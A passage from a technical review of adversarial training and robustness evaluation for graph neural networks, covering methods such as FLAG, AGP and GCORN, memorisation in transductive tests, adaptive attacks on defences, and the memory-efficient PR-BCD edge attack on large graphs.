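| GAT | 79.45 | 81.76 | – | – | 73.65 | 73.71 |
| DeeperGCN | 80.98 | 81.93 | 85.80 | 85.96 | 71.92 | 72.14 |

The largest gain was 2.3 points, for GAT on ogbn-products. A GCN gained 0.3 points on ogbn-arxiv, about the size of the variation between runs. On ogbn-proteins, which has no node features of its own, the GCN's score fell by 0.8 points. Kong and colleagues conjecture that adversarial perturbations raise clean accuracy when the features are discrete, as they often are in graphs, and lower it when they are continuous, as in images.

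These results don't measure robustness to attacks. FLAG doesn't define an attacker, because Kong and colleagues dropped the projection step that would keep the perturbation within a budget. They reasoned that nobody has established how large a feature change must be for people to notice it, and that large perturbations may help generalisation. These reasons make sense if the goal is clean accuracy. To assess the method as a defence, one would need to restore the budget and then attack the trained network.

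### Random noise does almost as well

Yang and colleagues' 2025 method, PerturbEmbedding, treats perturbations of features, edges and weights as special cases of perturbing the hidden layers. For edges, the argument takes one line:

(A + ΔA)XW = AXW + ΔA·XW

A change ΔA to the edges therefore has the same effect on the layer's output as adding ΔA·XW to it. The equation is correct, but it holds for one layer at a time and doesn't limit the size of the added term. A single new edge can change a node's hidden values far more than the small perturbations used in training, so training on those perturbations doesn't cover all single-edge changes. Yang and colleagues describe their method as perturbing every layer, unlike LAT-GCN. In their GCN experiments, however, they perturbed only the first layer's output, as Jin and Zhang had done.

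Yang and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial noise, which a second network learns to produce to raise the first network's loss. They tested both on seven graphs with three types of network. Random noise gave the higher clean accuracy in 11 of the 21 combinations and adversarial noise in ten. With 60% of Cora's nodes used for training, a GCN scored 87.3% without noise, 88.1% with random noise and 87.8% with adversarial noise. The gap was much larger on Squirrel, where a GCN scored 51.1% with random noise and 56.5% with adversarial noise.

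Searching for a damaging perturbation usually added little to clean accuracy. Random noise can also raise clean accuracy, which is a good reason not to treat an increase as a sign of robustness.

When Yang and colleagues compared PerturbEmbedding with older methods, they used whichever kind of noise had worked better on each graph, which favours their own method. In the same comparison, FLAG ran out of memory on Penn94, even though Kong and colleagues had designed it for large graphs.

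The attack tests of PerturbEmbedding changed only edges, so it remains unclear whether the method protects against attacks on node features. The tests added random edges, up to 30% of the original number, to Citeseer and Chameleon, and used Metattack and PGD with a 5% budget on Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon. The results appear only as plots, in which PerturbEmbedding generally did better than the other kinds of perturbation under random edge additions.

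### Prompts for pretrained networks

Many applications now start with a network that someone has already trained on a large unlabelled collection of graphs. Instead of retraining all its weights for a new task, one can freeze them and learn a small set of vectors, called prompts, that are added to the node features at each layer. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, applied adversarial training to the prompts alone:

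min over P of max over Eₓ, Eₐ of L(f(X + Eₓ, A + Eₐ; P), y)

P is the prompts, Eₓ the feature changes and Eₐ the edge changes. The attack takes ten gradient steps on Eₓ and Eₐ together. It clips the feature changes to a fixed range, keeps only the largest edge changes, and finally samples whole edge flips, much as Xu and colleagues' attack does. The method, AGP, then updates the prompts and the final classifier using three losses: one on the attacked graph, one on the clean graph, and one that penalises differences between the predictions on the two graphs. The prompts come to 2.6% of the network's parameters.

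The tests used seven sets of molecules, and the task in each was to predict a property such as toxicity. Each molecule is a separate graph with its own perturbation, so the problem is closer to image classification than to classifying the nodes of one citation graph. The network had been pretrained on two million molecules. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the seven sets. AdapterGNN, which also trains only a small part of the network, had the best average of the older methods in all three columns.

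| Fine-tuning | Clean | Edges attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 71.9 | 64.4 | 57.4 |
| AdapterGNN | 72.2 | 65.1 | 58.5 |
| AGP | 73.3 | 72.4 | 68.9 |

Against feature attacks alone, AGP scored 75.5 on the toxicity set Tox21, compared with 68.4 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the losses, and their results are the clearest evidence in this area that clean performance and robustness are separate. On BACE, one of the seven sets, prompts trained only on clean data scored 81.5 on clean molecules and 54.5 under attack, which is close to guessing. Training only on attacked data raised the attacked score to 77.4 but lowered the clean score to 78.7. Training with all three losses gave 82.9 on clean molecules and 78.1 under attack.

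None of the older methods in the comparison used adversarial training, so the results show that adversarial training helps, but not that it works better on prompts than on all the weights. The test attacks were also of the same kind as the training attacks, and they may not always have been effective. An effective attack should lower the score, but on the HIV set AGP scored 79.6 under the edge attack and 77.5 without it.

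Zhang and colleagues prove that for any corruption there is a set of prompts that cancels it exactly. For corrupted features, the prompt is the negative of the corruption, −Eₓ. But the defender would have to know the corruption to compute the prompts, and for edges the formula requires inverting the adjacency matrix with self-links, which may not be possible. The theorem shows that prompts are flexible enough to undo an attack, but the evidence that training finds good ones comes from the experiments.

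### Limiting the weights instead

GCORN, one of the defences in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, pushes a GNN's weight matrices towards being orthonormal during training instead of computing perturbations. An orthonormal weight matrix has columns of length one at right angles to each other, so multiplying by it never makes a change larger. GCORN's designers, who published it in 2024, derived an upper bound on a GNN's expected vulnerability to feature attacks and linked this bound to how close the weight matrices are to orthonormal. Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), covers the method in more detail.

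A simpler worst-case bound shows why this could help. In a two-layer GCN, multiplying by Â cannot enlarge a change to the features, and neither can ReLU. Only the weights can, so

‖change in scores‖ ≤ ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · ‖ΔX‖

where ‖W1‖ and ‖W2‖ are the most that each matrix can stretch any vector. If both can stretch a vector threefold, a feature change of size 0.1 can move the scores by up to 0.9. With orthonormal weights the limit is 0.1. The bound holds for every attack algorithm, including ones that nobody has invented yet, which is an advantage over any result measured with a particular attack.

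However, a smaller change in the scores doesn't always mean fewer errors. Dividing both matrices by three reduces the bound and the gap between the two highest scores ninefold, and every attack that worked before still works. Orthonormal weights help only if they reduce the bound by a larger factor than the gap. They may do so by preventing the network from amplifying perturbations in a few directions much more than in the rest, since an attacker would choose those directions.

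Abbahaddou extends the bound to attacks that change edges and features together. The thesis also describes RobustCRF, which can protect a trained network without retraining it. When the network is in use, RobustCRF adjusts each prediction on the assumption that similar inputs should get similar predictions. VAT uses almost the same assumption during training.

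## Why robustness measured on a known graph can be memorisation

In most tests so far, the network trained on a clean graph that already contained the test nodes, and the attacker changed that graph afterwards. Gosch and colleagues pointed out that a defender can pass such a test perfectly by keeping a copy of the clean graph. Training on pseudo-labels has a similar effect, and on Cora it accounts for most of the robustness that Xu and colleagues credited to adversarial training.

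### Keeping a copy of the graph

Take any trained network f and put one extra step in front of it. Whatever graph arrives at test time, the program discards it and gives f the stored clean graph instead. Call this combination g. If f classifies 82% of Cora's test nodes correctly on the clean graph, g classifies 82% correctly under every attack, because the attacker's changes never reach the network. This is Proposition 1 in Gosch and colleagues' study:

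clean error of f = clean error of g = error of g under attack

Here the error under attack is the share of test nodes that the network misclassifies after the worst permitted change.

Proposition 2 states that the same trick solves the min-max problem of adversarial training. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest clean error. Then

error of g with weights θ* under attack ≤ min over θ of (error of f with weights θ under attack)

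The proof relies on the fact that every usual budget lets the attacker choose to make no changes. For any weights, the error under the worst attack therefore can't be lower than the clean error. If the best weights misclassify 18% of nodes on the clean graph, no version of f can get below 18% under the worst attack, and g gets exactly 18% by using the stored graph.

Nobody can find θ* exactly, because it depends on the test labels. But Proposition 1 holds for any weights, so a defender can always remove the attack's whole effect without computing any perturbations.

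### Why the copy fails for new nodes

In the inductive setting, the stored graph doesn't contain the nodes to be classified. Suppose a new paper arrives with four citation links and an attacker adds a fifth. The stored graph contains none of the five, so the defender can't use it to tell which one is false. The defender can ignore all five and classify the paper by its words alone, or keep all five, including the false one.

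Gosch and colleagues define the error in this setting as an average over all the enlarged graphs that might arise, each of them attacked. No single stored graph matches them all, so neither proposition holds.

A defender with a copy of the known graph can still undo changes to edges between two nodes that were already in it. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) therefore direct the attack in *EvA* at edges with at least one end among the nodes under attack.

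### Where the gain on Cora came from

A GCN has no built-in way to store a graph, so the propositions only show that the test has a trivial solution. To see how much this matters in practice, Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora using ordinary training, adversarial training, self-training, and self-training combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training used PGD attacks with a budget of 10% of the edges. For self-training, an initial network used the clean graph to assign pseudo-labels to all the unlabelled nodes.

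Self-training alone produced most of the gain in accuracy under attack. Adding adversarial training raised that accuracy only slightly further, and adversarial training without pseudo-labels could even make the network less robust than ordinary training. Gosch and colleagues present these results as plots, so the exact gains aren't available. They found the same pattern with other types of network, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer.

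Pseudo-labels can help so much because the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes. During self-training, the network sees each test paper's words together with the topic that the initial network predicted from the clean graph. An attacker who later changes the paper's links leaves its words alone, so a network that has memorised the pairing can repeat the earlier prediction. Even if 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, a network that repeats them all scores 80% under any edge attack, the same as the initial network's accuracy on the clean graph.

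The comparison suggests that Xu and colleagues would have gained most of their six points on Cora without any adversarial perturbations. Some of the benefit of self-training is real, though, because it still raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora by about three points under a 10% attack when the test nodes were hidden.

### Almost perfect robustness

Gosch and colleagues then replaced the GCN with GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give a node's own features and those of nodes at each distance. They trained it with pseudo-labels and a PGD attack that could change as many edges as the graph contained. The table gives percentage accuracy on the clean graph and after test attacks with the same 100% budget. FGSM is a greedy attack that flips one edge at a time, and GreedyRBCD is a greedy variant of PR-BCD.

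| Test attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 81.8 | 71.8 |
| PGD | 81.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| PR-BCD | 81.4 | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| GreedyRBCD | 80.7 | 81.0 | 71.0 |
| FGSM | 80.6 | 80.9 | 71.0 |

Even the most damaging attack lowered accuracy on Cora by only 1.4 points. A GCN trained the same way lost accuracy quickly as the attack grew, probably because it always averages over neighbours and can't learn to leave them out.

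Gosch and colleagues concluded that GPRGNN had learned to behave like a network that ignores edges, and had memorised which pseudo-label went with each paper's words. Kipf and Welling's results support this explanation, because their words-only network reached 55.1% on Cora, also with 20 labels per class. GPRGNN could score 82% while hardly using the edges because its pseudo-labels came from a network that had used them. The two studies used different data splits, but this is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap.

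When test nodes are hidden during training, the model has no pseudo-labels to memorise for them. In that setting, the accuracy of a GPRGNN trained with a 20% budget fell from 79.9% to 66.3% on Cora under a 25% attack. The smaller training budget may account for part of the drop.

### Which earlier results are in doubt

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training on graphs, all transductive: two by Xu and colleagues (2019 and 2020) and one each by Deng and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, Jin and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021, on smoothing adversarial training), Li and colleagues (2022, on spectral adversarial training), and Guo and colleagues (2022, on adversarial contrastive learning).

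Memorisation doesn't necessarily explain all the results. Gosch and colleagues' experiments test Xu and colleagues' recipe, which uses fixed pseudo-labels. Deng and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Jin and Zhang instead penalise unstable predictions, and their targets for unlabelled nodes change as the network learns. These penalties can still apply to test nodes on the clean graph, so some information may leak, but the experiments don't measure how much.

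GraphDefense isn't on the list, but its tests on Cora and Citeseer appear to meet the same conditions. The test nodes were in the training graph, they received pseudo-labels from a network trained on the clean graph, and the attack came after training. Some of its gain may therefore be memorisation. Its unrealistic fractional edges could encourage this, because if the training attack makes the edges unreliable enough, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to memorise the pseudo-label for each paper's words. Repeating the experiment with pseudo-labels but no perturbations, and again with the test nodes hidden, would show how much of the gain is real robustness.

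### When the graph really is fixed

One can reply that filling in the missing labels of a fixed graph is a real task. A library might want to sort an archive of old papers that will receive no new ones by topic. All the words and links in the archive are then legitimate training data, and self-training is a sensible way to use them. If self-training makes the predictions more stable, that improvement is useful to the library even though the method would work less well on new papers.

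But an evasion attack makes little sense here. The library has the clean archive when it trains the network, so it can classify every paper once and save the answers. An attacker who adds false citations later can't change those answers. The library would need to run the network again only if something real had changed, such as a corrected citation or a new paper. A defence that restores the old graph would then remove that change along with the false citations.

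For this reason, Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters most when the data can also change naturally. If the attacker alters the archive before training, the attack is poisoning, and the library has no clean graph to memorise. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues likewise consider evasion mainly relevant to inductive learning and poisoning to transductive learning.

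Self-training can be useful on a fixed graph, but the robustness to evasion it provides there has little value, because a saved list of predictions is at least as secure.

### Attacks that know the defence

Hiding the test nodes isn't enough if the test attack is weak. An attack can only show that some nodes are vulnerable, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that researchers had tested almost none of them with adaptive attacks. Instead, they usually computed the edge changes against an ordinary GCN and then applied them to the defended network.

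Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven defences, usually the most cited of each type, before running any experiments. They adapted existing attacks to each defence and gave the attacker full knowledge of it.

| Defence | How it works | Main adaptation in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Uses only edges that survive the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation | Favours changes that the approximation preserves |
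| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner adjacency matrix along with the weights | Attacks several simplified copies trained from different random starts |
| GNNGuard | Gives little or no weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Stabilises the gradients and keeps them for filtered edges |
| RGCN | Represents nodes by distributions and gives less weight to uncertain values | Follows the defended network's own gradients |
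| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the features | Fixes the randomness and starts from a perturbation found against ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median | Changes the calculation so that every possible edge has a gradient |

SVD-GCN shows how much an adaptation can matter. It keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, given by its leading eigenvectors, and this removes most of the edges that Nettack adds. Gradients through the eigenvector calculation are too unstable to guide an attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced it with an approximation:

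LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W

LRA is the low-rank approximation, δA is the attacker's change, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of W estimates how much of an edge change survives the filter. It averages two scores, which measure how well the leading eigenvectors represent the node at each end of the edge. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the weight is 0.6, and the change counts at 60% of its normal effect in the attack. This steers the attack towards edges that the filter preserves, which in practice often lead to nodes with many links.

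On Cora-ML, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked all the test nodes together, with a budget of 5% of the edges for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% in one test and 9% in the other, while random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%. The first working version of the attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, and the one on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

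### Most of the reported robustness disappeared or shrank

To compare defences without choosing one budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changes. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. They stopped where the two meet, because beyond that point the defender would do better to discard the graph. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

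Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. This is a relative drop in the score, not 40 percentage points of accuracy. All seven defences were less robust than their original papers reported. Almost half did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the rest were about level with it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than reported. The undefended GCN was a fairly strong baseline because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both its hyperparameters and those of the defences for robustness.

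The defences had different weaknesses. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, although adding edges usually does more harm to an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested each network against the attacks designed for the others, and the attack designed for that network was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases.

"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" provides a collection of perturbed graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection hadn't included the graphs designed against it.

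Their evasion tests also used a known graph, so the defences could in principle have benefited from memorisation. This makes the poor results more convincing, since memorisation would tend to make a defence look better.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their seven defences, partly because it needs a clean graph. Ngo and colleagues later excluded it for the same reason. Training on perturbations of a poisoned graph might reinforce the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would also need a great deal of computation to differentiate through every attack computed during training. Mujkanovic and colleagues also considered adversarial training against edge changes an unsolved problem, because its gains had so far come from additions such as self-training.

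Their results therefore don't show that adversarial training fails under adaptive attacks. Adaptive evasion attacks are also easier to build against adversarial training than against the other defences. As with GraphDefense, the defence adds no component that an attack must get around, so an attack that follows the trained network's own gradients is already adaptive, though it may still miss the most damaging perturbations.

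### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have adopted these lessons unevenly. Ngo and colleagues kept the test nodes in the training graph in their 2026 benchmark. They also left out attacks designed to exploit each defence's mechanism, arguing that real attackers and defenders don't know each other's methods. That assumption is reasonable for many applications, but without those attacks their ranking is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. GNNGuard, their best defence on the citation graphs, misclassified only 5% of targets on average after one edge change at test time, although Mujkanovic and colleagues had found it less robust than reported.

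*GPromptShield* (2026) treats adaptive attacks as a standard for evaluation and explains why so many defences fail against them. A defence often relies on one property to tell false edges from real ones, such as the similarity of the two nodes, and an attacker can choose false edges that look real by that measure. As an alternative, the paper describes a detector trained on edges generated by an attack. Like adversarial training, this approach depends on how well the training attack represents later ones.

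*RGDM* (2026) includes a limited adaptive test of its own defence, which adds synthetic structure to a graph before another defence, SG-GSR, trains on it. The attacker knows about the added structure and perturbs the final graph instead of the original. RGDM still outperformed SG-GSR alone on every dataset, by statistically significant margins. But the test used only Metattack at a single budget of 25%, and the paper states that the gains don't certify robustness against arbitrary white-box attacks.

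The most worrying results for adversarial training come from EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues that uses no gradients. It starts with many random sets of edge changes and measures the network's accuracy under each. It keeps the most damaging sets, combines parts of them, changes some edges at random, and repeats. Because it only needs the network's predictions, it can be applied to any defence without redesign, though it has to run the network many times.

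On unseen Cora-ML nodes, with a 10% budget, EvA lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy to 42.0%, compared with 58.5% for PR-BCD. Much of EvA's strength comes from targeting accuracy directly. A basic version that tried to raise the cross-entropy loss instead left the GCN at 76.9%, which would have made the undefended network seem quite robust.

EvA also did more damage than PR-BCD to a GCN trained against PR-BCD. Gosch and colleagues' tests on unseen nodes use PR-BCD and LR-BCD, so the accuracies they report for adversarial training are probably too high as well. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried training against EvA, but this made the networks only slightly more robust.

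## Edge attacks that fit in memory on large graphs

Adversarial training needs a new attack before every weight update, so it can only run on graphs that the attack can handle. The PGD edge attack stores a value for every pair of nodes, so it runs out of memory on an 11 GB graphics card even for PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced PR-BCD, which stores values for only a small, changing block of pairs. In 2023, Gosch and colleagues used a version of PR-BCD to train a network on ogbn-arxiv.

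### Fourteen billion pairs

The 169,343 papers in ogbn-arxiv form about 14.3 billion pairs. At four bytes each, storing one number per pair takes 57 GB, and storing the full square matrix, which holds every pair twice, takes 115 GB. Storing only the 1.17 million edges that exist takes 23 MB. The attack can't store only those edges, because it also needs gradients for pairs without an edge to choose which edges to add.

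PGD has to store the full adjacency matrix, the gradients and several intermediate results. PubMed's matrix takes 1.6 GB, but an attack based on it needs about 20 GB. Memory grows with the square of the number of nodes, and Geisler and colleagues extrapolated that PGD would need about a terabyte for ogbn-arxiv. For ogbn-products, which has 2.4 million nodes, the matrix alone would take 24 terabytes.

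### How PR-BCD works

PR-BCD stands for projected randomized block coordinate descent. An attack with a limited budget flips very few pairs, so nearly all of the 14.3 billion values would end up at zero, and there is no need to store them. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a block of b random pairs and set their values to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for these b values only, and move each value in the direction that raises the loss.
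3. Project the values onto the budget, as in PGD.
4. Keep the pairs whose values are above zero and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half of the block would stay, drop the pairs with the lowest values until half of it is free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds. Then stop replacing pairs and refine the remaining values with shrinking steps.
6. Turn the values into whole edge flips by random sampling, as in PGD.

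Suppose the budget is one flip and the block has four pairs, with values of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 after the projection. The attack keeps the first two pairs and draws two new ones to replace the others. If the next gradient step adds 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, the total rises to 1.9. The projection subtracts 0.3 from each value and clips negative results to 0, which leaves 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. One of the new pairs now has a higher value than the second pair, which will soon drop out if its gradient stays small.

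In the last step, Geisler and colleagues replaced the first random sample with the pairs with the highest values, up to the budget. This guarantees at least one valid set of flips.

PR-BCD searches only part of the graph. On ogbn-arxiv, its block held 10 million node pairs, or 0.07% of the total, so 400 rounds of replacement could cover at most 4 billion pairs, about 28%. The attack will therefore usually miss the best set of flips, but many other sets do nearly as much harm. On Cora-ML, with a 10% budget, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD lowered it to 66.2%. This comparison favours PR-BCD, because its block held about a quarter of all pairs. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although more rounds could make up for a small block.

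### Memory and the largest graphs attacked

The attack needs memory proportional to the block size b, in addition to what the network needs. The block should be larger than the budget, which is usually a percentage of the edges, so in practice the memory grows with the number of edges rather than the number of node pairs. The table gives the figures for attacks on a GCN.

| Graph | Full adjacency matrix | Pairs in block | Memory for PR-BCD | Time per step |
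|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.03 GB | 1 million | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| PubMed | 1.56 GB | 2.5 million | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
| ogbn-arxiv | 114.7 GB | 10 million | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

From Cora-ML to ogbn-arxiv, the number of pairs grows about 3,600-fold and the memory 13-fold.

Geisler and colleagues attacked all the test nodes together on graphs as large as ogbn-products. On that graph, the network itself was the memory bottleneck, because ordinary training of a three-layer GCN needs almost 30 GB. They fitted the attack onto a 32 GB GPU by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores edges.

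Attacks on single nodes can scale to larger graphs because they only need to consider node pairs that include the target. Geisler and colleagues ran them on a citation graph of 111 million papers, using a block of 2,500 pairs and less than 3 GB of memory. They attacked PPRGo, a network that averages once over a limited number of relevant nodes instead of collecting information layer by layer.

Under a 10% budget, a GCN lost 22% of its accuracy on Cora-ML, 67% on ogbn-arxiv and 38% on ogbn-products. These figures suggest that large graphs are more fragile, but the way the budget is counted exaggerates the difference. On ogbn-arxiv, the budget is a share of all edges, while only 29% of the nodes are test nodes, so a 10% budget allows about 117,000 edge changes, or 2.4 per test node.

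### Spending the budget on the right nodes

In an attack on the whole test set, the loss function determines which nodes the changes target. Cross-entropy is a poor choice. If a node is already misclassified and the probability of its true class falls from 10% to 1%, the loss rises by ln 10, or 2.3, but accuracy stays the same. If the probability of another node's true class falls from 55% to 45% in a two-class problem, the loss rises by only 0.2, but the network makes a new error. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours changes that affect the first node. In some tests on a one-layer GCN, the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its level without an attack.

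This problem is worse on large graphs, because the budget is often small compared with the number of nodes. A GCN misclassifies about 14,000 of ogbn-arxiv's test papers before any attack, and an attack can waste edge changes on any of them.

The margin loss with a cut-off, which Xu and colleagues also tried, ignores nodes once they are misclassified. But it gives every correctly classified node the same weight, so the attack may waste changes on nodes it has no hope of flipping. Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh margin instead:

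loss = tanh(highest score of a wrong class − score of the true class)

These are the scores before the softmax. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and about 0.01 at 3 or −3. A node on the boundary between two classes therefore gets about 100 times as much weight as a node that the network classifies confidently, whether correctly or not.

They also tested cross-entropy over correctly classified nodes only. This masked version worked well for greedy attacks but was little better than ordinary cross-entropy for PGD. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient is zero, so the values of the edge flips that caused the error stop increasing, while the projection keeps reducing them. Eventually the node is classified correctly again. The tanh margin avoids this by pushing nodes some way past the decision boundary.

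The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, in per cent, under PGD attacks that differ only in the loss. Clean accuracy was 82.7%.

| Budget | Cross-entropy | Margin with cut-off | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| 10% | 72.0 | 75.1 | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| 25% | 61.8 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 53.7 |

The tanh margin did 2.5 times as much damage as cross-entropy with a 1% budget and 1.4 times as much with a 25% budget, so the choice of loss matters most when the attacker can make few changes. On ogbn-arxiv, another loss was slightly stronger than the tanh margin for budgets above 7.5%, probably because the attacker then has several changes for each test node and can use them to attack confident predictions.

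A training attack that wastes its budget would expose the network to few of the changes that cause new errors. Gosch and colleagues used the tanh margin both for the attack and as the network's training loss.

### Adversarial training on ogbn-arxiv

Geisler and colleagues thought PR-BCD was well suited to adversarial training but left this for later because of the extra computation. Gosch and colleagues used LR-BCD, which adds a limit on the changes at each node, to adversarially train GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give nodes at each distance. Each training attack took 20 steps with a block of 3 million pairs. Training needed less than 20 GB of memory and about 10 seconds per epoch. They estimated that the all-pairs method would need several terabytes of memory. At 10 seconds per epoch, the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take more than eight hours, but training stops early if the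 loss on the attacked validation nodes hasn't improved for 200 epochs.

The training graph contains only the older 54% of the papers, which form about 4.2 billion pairs. A 20-step attack examines at most 60 million of these pairs, or less than 2%. However, each epoch starts with a new random block, and the earlier results with greedy attacks on Cora suggest that training doesn't require the strongest available attack.

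Gosch and colleagues measured how many edges an attacker had to change before GPRGNN did worse than a network that ignores edges. Training with a 10% budget doubled this number compared with ordinary training.

Memorisation can't explain this result, because the training graph didn't include the test papers. Self-training can't explain it either, because every paper in the training graph already had a true label.

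The doubling starts from a low level, though, because attacks that changed only 1% or 2% of the edges were already very effective on this graph. Adversarial training improved most of the networks tested, but not in every case. GPRGNN's learned weights helped most at small attack budgets, while networks with fixed weights sometimes did better at large ones. The test also used LR-BCD, the same kind of attack as in training. EvA's results on Cora-ML suggest that a gradient-free search could do more damage.

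### Sampled neighbours and injected nodes

PR-BCD passes the whole graph through the network at every step, so it can't attack the whole graph if the network itself doesn't fit in memory. Mini-batch training avoids this limit. GraphDefense used it on Reddit, perturbing only the links between a batch of posts and their sampled neighbours. GraphDefense nearly doubled accuracy under the heaviest attack.

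A batch of 128 nodes, with ten sampled neighbours each and ten more for each of those neighbours, involves at most 14,208 nodes. The larger of the two matrices has 1,408 rows and 14,208 columns, about 20 million entries, and takes up 80 MB. Its size depends on the batch and not on the graph, so the method would work equally well on a graph of 100 million nodes.

The disadvantage is that the training attack can only use nodes in the batch. On Reddit, a batch of 14,208 nodes contains 6% of the posts, and the most damaging new neighbour for a given post is probably outside it. PR-BCD can sample any pair of nodes in the graph. A global budget is also hard to enforce across batches, because the attack runs on each batch separately and can't shift changes to more vulnerable nodes in another.

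The Graph Robustness Benchmark (Zheng et al., 2021) tested adversarial training on graphs of several sizes, using injection attacks. In these, the attacker keeps the existing edges and adds new nodes with their own features and links. This needs far less memory than flipping arbitrary edges. With 500 new nodes on ogbn-arxiv, there are about 85 million possible links to existing papers, and storing one number for each takes 0.34 GB, compared with 57 GB for arbitrary edge flips.

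Results for injection attacks don't carry over directly to edge flips, because an attacker who can only add nodes can't delete a link or join two existing papers. According to Ngo and colleagues, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues concentrates on evasion attacks against the whole test set and doesn't cover poisoning or attacks on chosen targets. But Gosch and colleagues credit Zheng and colleagues with raising the memorisation problem for injection attacks two years before their own study.

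### Large graphs in recent defence tests

Tests on large graphs are still uncommon and often use weak attacks. Geisler and colleagues knew of no earlier defence that scaled to graphs much larger than PubMed. GNNGuard's original tests included a subset of ogbn-arxiv with just 20% of its nodes and 6% of its edges. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, five of the six graphs have fewer than 20,000 nodes. The sixth is ogbn-arxiv, where most attacks ran out of time or memory.

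*RGDM*, published in November 2026, includes tests on Reddit and ogbn-arxiv, but the only attack on these two graphs is an improved version of DICE, because stronger ones did not scale. The original DICE uses every node's class to randomly delete edges within classes and add edges between them. Geisler and colleagues ran the original DICE and PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv, each with a 10% budget. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a GCN, PPRGo, and PPRGo with a soft median, which gives less weight to neighbours far from the median.

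| Network | Clean | DICE | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.6 | 67.1 | 23.5 |
| PPRGo | 69.9 | 66.2 | 50.7 |
| PPRGo with soft median | 68.4 | 65.4 | 56.7 |

DICE lowered the GCN's accuracy by 3.5 points and PR-BCD lowered it by 47. Under DICE, the undefended GCN was the most accurate of the three networks and the soft-median defence the least accurate. PR-BCD reversed the order. The test design may explain part of the reversal, because the PR-BCD changes were computed against the GCN and applied to the other two networks. The improved DICE may also be stronger than the original. Even so, a defence that works against random changes, even well-informed ones, may give little protection against optimised ones.

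Stronger attacks can also run on graphs the size of ogbn-arxiv. Mujkanovic and colleagues left large graphs out of their main study, partly because most defences don't scale well, but in an appendix they ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv against Cosine-GCN, which adapts Jaccard-GCN's edge filter to continuous features. The attack used a block of one million node pairs. It searched for 200 steps, then ran 50 more on the best block it had found.

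PR-BCD can also be used for poisoning, the kind of attack RGDM defends against. The simplest way is to compute an evasion attack and retrain the network on the altered graph. Geisler and colleagues did this for single targets on ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of each target's degree. The retrained GCN misclassified 82% of the targets, compared with 52% when the changes came from SGA, the attack that searches a small subgraph around the target. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) builds PR-BCD's block search into a poisoning attack that takes the retraining into account, so that the attack can run on larger graphs.

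## Learnable message passing tested on unseen nodes

Adversarial training can only help if the network can learn to be less sensitive to false edges. A GCN has few ways to do this, because its formula fixes how each node mixes with its neighbours. Gosch and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with GPRGNN, which learns the mixing rule, and tested it on nodes that were absent during training. On Citeseer, GPRGNN's accuracy was 70% under an attack budget that reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy to 45%. Self-training explains much of this difference, but adversarial training also contributed, and it helped GPRGNN more than it helped the GCN.

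### What a GCN can't adjust

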